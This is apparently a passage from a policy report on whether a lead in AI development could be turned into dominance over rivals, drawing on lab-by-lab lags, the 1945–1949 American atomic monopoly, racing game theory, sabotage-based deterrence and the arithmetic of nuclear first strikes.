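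Independent rediscovery is harder to prove, because competitors hear about each other's work, but simultaneous results suggest that it happens. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index, and neither could have copied the other's finished product. In China, several companies have each had the best open model at some point. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. With that many competent competitors, stopping any one of them would do little to protect a lead.

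### What keeps leaders ahead

Computing power lets a leader train larger models and run more experiments, but it doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Epoch's estimates, some of which it labels speculative, suggest that a follower needs relatively little computing power to match a level of capability that someone else has already reached.

| Model | Release | Operations used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
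| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the computing. It also overtook Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth of the computing. Computing power therefore seems to matter most for getting somewhere first. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about an unusually large improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview, speculates that the model took around 10²⁷ operations. The author expects that progress may slow again if the extra computing explains the jump.

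A leader needs computing power to use its models as well as to train them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as an ordinary user gets. A follower that has matched a leader's model on a benchmark may be unable to run its own model on that scale.

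The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to keep this advantage out of China's reach. Ahmed names these controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. But the Chinese lag averaged seven months over a period when the controls were in force almost throughout, so they have not produced a lead of years. They may have stopped China from catching up, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The controls also don't help one American company get ahead of another.

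There is good evidence that leaders now keep important discoveries secret. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thought they did not already have that information.

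### Whether AI has begun to widen the lead

METR's assessment is also the best evidence that the feedback in Sytsma's model has started. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of it, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence.

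Anthropic's own figures also suggest faster progress. In August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, at the low end of METR's range. Naam is more sceptical about the trend. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated.

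A lead grows only if the leader gains more from AI-led research than its followers do. The leader could do so by starting earlier. A follower on the same path as Anthropic but six months behind in August would have been where Anthropic was just before Anthropic's AI began to lead a noticeable share of research. The advantage could be brief, since the follower's AI would reach the same stage six months later. Other American companies with models as good as Anthropic's may not be behind at all.

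### Widening, steady or narrowing

The American lead over China, measured in months, looks steady. CAISI's two estimates for 2026, of eight and six months, lie on either side of the average since 2023, and the difference between them is too small to show a trend. Open models have probably fallen a little further behind closed ones since late 2025, though the finding that their lag in cyber capabilities was shrinking is evidence against a general widening. The order of the leading American companies changes too often for any of them to have a secure lead.

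If progress speeds up while the lag between two developers stays the same, the capability gap between them grows. If the pace has doubled, a six-month lag now represents as much progress as a one-year lag did before. The gap between American and Chinese developers is probably growing in this way, but the main evidence for the faster pace comes from one company and depends on models that outsiders cannot compare with competitors' unreleased ones.

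The first two premises of the argument for racing therefore hold better for countries than for companies. The United States has led China since at least 2023. The estimated lag is several months, and that estimate would have to be badly wrong for the two countries to be tied or several years apart. It is much less certain whether the lead is growing, because the companies best placed to find out have a commercial reason not to disclose it.

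## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The third premise of the argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader power over rivals who respond. The best historical test of this premise is the period from 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. This is the 49-month gap in Bostrom's table of past races. Throughout it, the United States was the only country with a weapon that could ruin a city in a single raid, and it was also the richest country in the world. In the same four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin.

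### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

Figures from the US Department of Energy show how small the arsenal was. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total power in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

In a memo reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, forecast production of three bombs a month in August, rising to seven a month by December. The United States built only seven in all of 1946. Many scientists had left the project when the war ended, and in 1946 engineers shut down one of its three plutonium reactors to keep it from wearing out.

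Delivering the bombs was also difficult. According to political scientist Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), only the B-29 bomber could carry them until 1948, and until the middle of that year only 30 to 35 B-29s had been modified to do so. These planes could not reach Soviet targets from the United States, so they needed bases abroad. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the American bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a mock attack, and no crew hit the target. Half the simulated drops missed by more than 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles.

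Few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, said in a January 1949 speech that he did not know the number (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

### What a war would have required

Within weeks of Japan's surrender, American planners began to work out how many atomic bombs they would need against the Soviet Union. The War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) lists 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance, 15 of them in the highest category. The planners thought 39 bombs would put those 15 out of action. They added 10 for enemy air bases and 10 for cutting off battlefields, for a total of 59. Because of losses and misses, they expected only 48 per cent of the bombs to be effective, so the minimum stock was 59 ÷ 0.48, or 123. Destroying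 all 66 cities would take a stock of 466. Groves replied that these numbers were excessive, since each bomb ruined a larger area than the planners had assumed and a city did not have to be flattened to stop functioning.

The United States had 50 bombs in 1948, when the Berlin blockade began, and did not pass the minimum of 123 until 1949. By then its officers doubted that even a successful attack would win a war. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assessed a plan to strike 70 urban areas in about a month. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They concluded that it would not bring about surrender and would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. They also judged that Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle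 East, though fuel shortages would weaken them later.

These estimates assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, but planners in 1945 had expected fewer than half to do so. Harmon and colleagues still wanted the attack ready for early use, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

The Soviet army was the main reason bombs alone were not enough. In March 1949, Avey reports, the Western powers could muster about ten divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American plans therefore assumed that Western troops would abandon most of the continent, bombers would attack Soviet industry for months, and a much larger army would then fight its way back. The first of these plans, Pincher, depended on forward air bases that the United States did not yet have. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War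 Plans* adds that the planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to choose targets in detail.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The monopoly's value also depended on how long it would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects well-placed Americans' predictions of its duration.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
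| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

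People with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly, and they were more wrong. Unlike most forecasters, Groves knew that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, because shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could strip factories from occupied countries, send prospectors across Central Asia and ignore the needs of his impoverished population.

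The Soviet test surprised even the people whose estimates had been nearly right. Gordin's explanation is that those who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. Forecasters also seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so those who agreed on a number sometimes had contradictory reasons for it. Institutional interests affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured short forecasts, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured long ones. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union who could have settled the matter.

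Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The design spared Soviet physicists much trial and error, and historians often estimate that it saved them one or two years. But the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build the plants to process it. Even with stolen designs, a wartime head start on the physics and the resources a dictatorship could command, it took slightly longer after Hiroshima to build a bomb than the whole Manhattan Project had taken. Groves knew a great deal about the spying, yet he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

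### The Baruch Plan

While the monopoly lasted, the United States could offer to give it up in exchange for a guarantee that nobody else would build a bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented such an offer to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors to look for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was running.

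Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then settle the means of control, with the veto intact. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

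The order of the steps was a serious obstacle because each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible one. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check for cheating. Baruch's plan would also have left the Americans as the only people who had ever built a bomb, and inspections could not remove that knowledge. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had little reason to freeze it at that point. Americans who believed Groves's forecasts also had little reason to offer better terms.

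### The case for striking first

Some people concluded that the United States should use force, or at least threaten it, before the monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1946 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international government, even at the risk of war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces similar ideas within the American armed forces. General Orvil Anderson, who became commandant of the Air War College, reasoned that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States, so attacking that force would count as defence.

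In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States revise its notion of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, brought this recommendation to President Truman's attention and did not argue against it.

Truman rejected preventive war, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the idea's failure to an American ideal of never throwing the first punch and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Another reason, based on the military estimates, is that a preventive war would probably have begun with the loss of Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect. When Anderson publicly recommended such a war in 1950, after the Soviet test, the Air Force removed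 him from his post.

Truman was reluctant to use the bomb even in a war someone else had started. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, where the defence secretary asked him to transfer the bombs from a civilian commission to the military. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he refused the request two days later. That September, however, he told military leaders that he would order its use if necessary.

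### Soviet conduct in Berlin

After the war, the United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany and the western part of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948, as the three powers prepared to create a West German state, the Soviet Union cut Berlin's road, rail and river links to the West. This was the first direct confrontation between American and Soviet forces, and Stalin began it a year before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

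Avey points out how much the Soviet Union held back. It did not shoot down or seriously obstruct the aircraft supplying the city, and its officers kept helping to manage the air routes. It could easily have jammed Western radar but chose not to. It allowed some trade between western Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone, and it made no preparations for a wider war. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

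This fits an earlier pattern. In 1945 and 1946 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, kept troops in Iran past an agreed deadline and demanded a say over the Turkish Straits, and each time he backed down when the West resisted. He publicly dismissed atomic bombs as a way to frighten "those with weak nerves", but privately told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power. He later said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on his country.

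An American attempt to exploit this fear had little visible effect. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain, but the planes could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Avey adds that Soviet leaders already expected the Americans to use the bomb in any major war, so the flights gave them no new information.

Avey admits there is little direct evidence that the bomb influenced Stalin's decisions over Berlin. The Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war, having just lost more than 20 million people in one. Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway, who concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force and less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak.

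### Why countries without the bomb confront those that have it

Berlin was one of several confrontations between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. One standard count lists 16 wars between such states from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. Avey's explanation starts with the drawbacks of using the weapons. A nuclear strike can destroy the territory at stake, harm allies, outrage neutral countries and encourage others to build bombs. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore fight one that has them, provided it never becomes so dangerous that the benefits of a strike would outweigh these drawbacks.

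The theory implies that weak states have more freedom to fight than strong ones. China could attack American troops in Korea in 1950 because it did not threaten the survival of the United States. The Soviet Union had to be careful because it could have conquered much of Europe, which would have given the Americans a strong reason to use the bomb.

Avey finds that wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states mostly pit a rich country against a much poorer one. In the median case, the gap in income per head is three to five times as large as in wars without nuclear states. Because nuclear states are usually rich, most of their opponents would be poorer anyway, so Avey also checks how often disputes turn into wars. He finds that this happens more often when the nuclear state is far ahead in income. When he measures strength by military spending per soldier, the result depends heavily on the cutoff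 he uses to separate equal from unequal opponents. Israel, which often fought several neighbours at once, does not fit the pattern well.

Scholars disagree about what nuclear weapons can achieve beyond deterrence. Some of the studies Avey reviews found that nuclear states tend to win crises against non-nuclear opponents, and win them quickly. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, concluded that the bomb has given states "precious little coercive leverage". The American monopoly better supports their view, since the United States could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe, accept the Baruch Plan or stop work on its own bomb.

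### Too small, unused or merely influential

One explanation for the lack of American dominance is that the lead was too small, which is hard to dispute for 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and about three dozen aircraft to carry them. But the arsenal was small partly by choice. If Groves's rate of seven bombs a month had held from January 1946, the United States would have reached the planners' minimum of 123 by the middle of 1947, two years before the Soviet test. The government also did less to keep its scientists and train its crews than one set on domination would have done.

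Truman was reluctant to use the American lead, but the estimates of Harmon and colleagues are evidence against the explanation that the lead was decisive and he passed up an easy victory. A longer war might have gone better for the United States, which could keep making bombs in factories that Soviet aircraft could not effectively attack. But it would still have had to retake Europe and occupy the Soviet Union, the largest country on Earth, and even that would have fallen short of Bostrom's standard of complete world domination.

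The record best fits a third view, that the monopoly gave the United States influence but not dominance. It probably made Stalin both more cautious and more stubborn, and gave him an urgent reason to catch up. How much of his caution was due to the bomb is uncertain. The other two explanations help explain why this influence was limited, because a small arsenal and a reluctant president both made American threats less useful.

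### What carries over to other technologies

Counting a lead from the first successful test can greatly overstate how long the leader has to use it. The United States was the only country with the bomb for 49 months, but it had as many bombs as its planners wanted for less than a year of that period. It also needed aircraft, bases, trained crews and knowledge of its targets. A leader in AI would likewise need computers, and for many purposes factories or armed forces, before it could act on its systems' results.

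AI is also hard to forecast. Gordin considers the Soviet bomb an easier case than artificial general intelligence, because American forecasters had one rival to watch and already knew how the technology worked. AI forecasters face corporate secrecy and disagree about what they are predicting.

Other features of the bomb made it harder to turn into dominance than some technologies might be. A stock of bombs does not help to design better ones, whereas AI can help to improve AI. Each bomb took scarce material and skilled labour, while a developer can copy a trained model onto as many suitable computers as it has. Using the bomb also meant killing people in cities, which Truman found abhorrent. A leading country that could disable a rival's weapons without mass killing would have less reason to hold back. However, today's strongest rivals have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not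 have in 1945.

The monopoly provides almost no evidence about the fourth premise, that the winner controls what it built. American officials argued over who should hold the bombs, but the bombs had no aims and could not act on their own.

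## Whether a lead can be turned into dominance over rivals who respond

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to give the first country that has it the dominance that the atomic bomb did not give the United States. He argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such a country could set the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers to work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then leave its rivals decades behind. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

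### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner illustrates what such a lead can do with the 1991 war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, yet it destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

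As with Kokotajlo's thirty-year leads, the arithmetic makes a stronger case for a lead of years than for one of months. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals only five years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner has a separate argument for short leads. He thinks a few months might separate AI of roughly human level from AI far beyond it, and that the stronger systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

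The coalition also led in weapons it had already built and its crews knew how to use. A leader in AI would have to turn a research result into working weapons and train people to use them. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security, who often named adoption by the armed forces as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process".

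Skill mattered in the 1991 Gulf War too. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's technology was so deadly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Some US Marines fought in tanks a generation older than the US Army's best and still had very light losses.

Above all, Iraq could do little in return. It had no nuclear weapons, and it let the coalition assemble forces in neighboring countries for more than five months. The coalition also had a limited aim and left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States and its allies removed him in 2003, they beat his army within weeks and then spent years fighting an insurgency. The 1991 war is good evidence that a lead of decades can win battles overwhelmingly, but poor evidence that a lead can make a nuclear-armed rival obey.

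### A rival whose AI is only slightly worse

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at all mental work.

1. Someone could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
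3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is racing, or probably will.

They dispute the second and fourth. Against the second, they argue that people who expect AGI to bring dominance seem to imagine a threshold that puts whoever crosses it above everyone who hasn't. If AI instead improves through many small levels, a country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI.

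A decisive advantage would then require a wide gap in capability, which a follower can prevent by stealing the leader's model, sabotaging its training or bombing its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so even a large lead in software might not produce those weapons quickly. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap, but it would also make it less likely that any human group would control the result.

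The fourth assumption matters because a race can be self-fulfilling. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw too little government investment and too much open publication to say that a race to AGI had begun. They thought a country that started racing would convince its rival to join.

They express the whole argument as a game between two countries. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers, with higher numbers better.

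| Outcome | Value to a country, on the usual case for racing | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the usual payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of racing alone because dominance might not follow, and the payoff of a two-sided race because it makes a catastrophe more likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only narrowly true, because on the revised payoffs racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that distrusts its rival would therefore still race, so their case depends on a country's ability to stop its rival from racing, by agreement or by threats.

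### When a follower would attack

A follower's best response depends on how suddenly it expects the leader to pull ahead. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that leads in AI and a permanently trailing rival that can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI appear gradually, the rival loses more by attacking than by waiting, but waiting might be worse than a war if AI could abruptly give the leader a decisive advantage.

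A simple calculation shows how strongly the choice depends on what the follower believes. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project will bring dominance, *D* the harm this would do the follower, *s* the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *A* the harm that the attack and its consequences would do the follower. Attacking is worthwhile if

*s* × *p* × *D* > *A*.

Suppose an attack has an even chance of working. If the follower thinks the leader has a 10 per cent chance of achieving dominance, it should attack only if being dominated is more than 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, the threshold falls to 2.5 times. The more people believe Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead would be decisive, the more reason rivals have to attack before the leader can use it.

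Nobody Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident that they could predict how AI will affect international security. The paper suggests that this uncertainty may have produced "a period of false stability", in which governments put off expensive responses because experts cannot say whether they are necessary.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority. They propose a policy based on the follower's incentive to attack. Each side would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects, which would discourage both from starting them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

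The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in retaliation, but MAIM works by pre-emption. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage is feasible because data centres are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

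The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss which projects they would attack, accept some inspection, and avoid fortifying their own data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

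Deterrence requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could count chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, took senior American officials by surprise. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence and attack. If each side fears that the other is about to make this mistake, both have a reason to attack first. Spying to check a rival's progress can also look exactly like spying to steal its technology.

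Other critics say MAIM lacks a clear threshold for attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement. David Abecassis objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. They add that deterrence can work with vague thresholds. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said which attacks would qualify, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

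The comparison to a blackout is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a blackout, but a laboratory could cross the AI threshold without any outward sign.

The threat may also be too mild to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one that carries on until a rival wrecks it, so it might as well carry on. Threats higher on the escalation ladder address this objection by putting more than the project at risk, but they also make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with strong cyber forces have seldom used cyberattacks to do severe, well-aimed damage in wartime. If AI companies improve their defences, missiles might be the only credible threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without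 MAIM, which at least gives rivals ways to signal before they fight.

Some RAND researchers prefer to reduce the fear behind such attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over an all-out race, and draws on the changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

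Sabotage can undermine the case for racing even if it never produces stable deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to slow AI development without stopping it, since better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. But a six-month delay would be enough to erase a lead of that length. The leader can also sabotage its rival, and better AI might help it attack and defend itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome, with considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

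### Nuclear retaliation

A follower that fails to stop the leader's AI may still have nuclear weapons. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that these weapons are the main limit on what an AI leader could do. A country with a secure second strike can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own, so a stronger rival cannot safely threaten its territory or government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

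To escape this limit, a leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, cut the communications through which the rival's leaders would order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation harmless. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would make this possible. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage weapons in secret, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

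To succeed, a first strike has to destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines, silos and mobile launchers at once. It could still fail even if it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, assuming each result is independent of the others.

| Targets | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |

To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. In practice the results would not be independent, because a single flaw in the plan could save many targets at once. Complete success is therefore more likely than in the table, but so is complete failure.

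A single surviving submarine can be enough to retaliate, since it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile defences would help the attacker, but they would also have to be nearly perfect. If 30 warheads survived and the defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4 per cent.

The attacker also could not test its plan on the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, and even if he believed it, attacking would put American cities at risk if the system was wrong.

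Submarines are the hardest targets to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines. Road-mobile missiles are easier to find because AI is already good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. But a defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and so preserve nuclear deterrence.

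### Cheap weapons and windows of vulnerability

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that deterrence would survive a large lead. He thinks it has lasted because a disarming strike would be too expensive, and that AI could change that. In his example, a new nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the country building missiles can always stay ahead of the defence for less money. If AI cut the leader's interceptor cost to $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could counter each missile the follower added for a tenth of its cost.

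The example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, which would only make the two weapons equally expensive. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. Research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, so eliminating those costs entirely would cut total costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and components. Still, equal costs might be enough for a leader that was also much richer than its rival.

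A very fast takeoff could help the leader by leaving its rival no time to respond. Winter-Levy said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than other states can adapt to them. Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing. If AI made research in this field ten times faster from 2030, it would gain a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol, sensors would be decades ahead of what the submarines' designers had expected.

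Something similar happened on a smaller scale from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack, which would have required destroying Soviet land-based missiles at the same time.

The fastest ways to gain an advantage over a nuclear rival are also the hardest to trust. A leader could secretly use AI to reanalyse satellite images and intercepted signals, and the rival might not know its weapons had become easier to find. But the leader could not be sure the analysis was right. A large network of sensors and interceptors would be more dependable, but it would take longer to build, and the rival would notice the construction. The rival could respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them as soon as its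 radars appeared to show an attack. Preparing to launch that quickly would also make an accidental war more likely.

Nuclear retaliation therefore looks like a strong obstacle to turning a lead of the present size into dominance. The main exception is a sudden jump in capability, and no one can say how likely that is. But retaliation protects only the nine countries with nuclear weapons and, less certainly, their allies. A leader might dominate many other countries without gaining a decisive strategic advantage over the world.

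### Willingness to use an advantage

Even a leader that could disarm its rivals might decide not to. President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union because, he said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale, who quotes this remark in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that an advantage should count as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. By his definition, the same weapon could give a decisive advantage to a ruthless government but not to a democracy. Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it, which makes it easier to ask what would happen if a weapon changed hands.

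Reluctance to strike first may also depend on the weapon. Pimpale thinks that accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and that governments have accepted that many deaths when starting wars. Disabling a rival's weapons without killing anyone would remove even more of the reluctance that Truman and Eisenhower felt.

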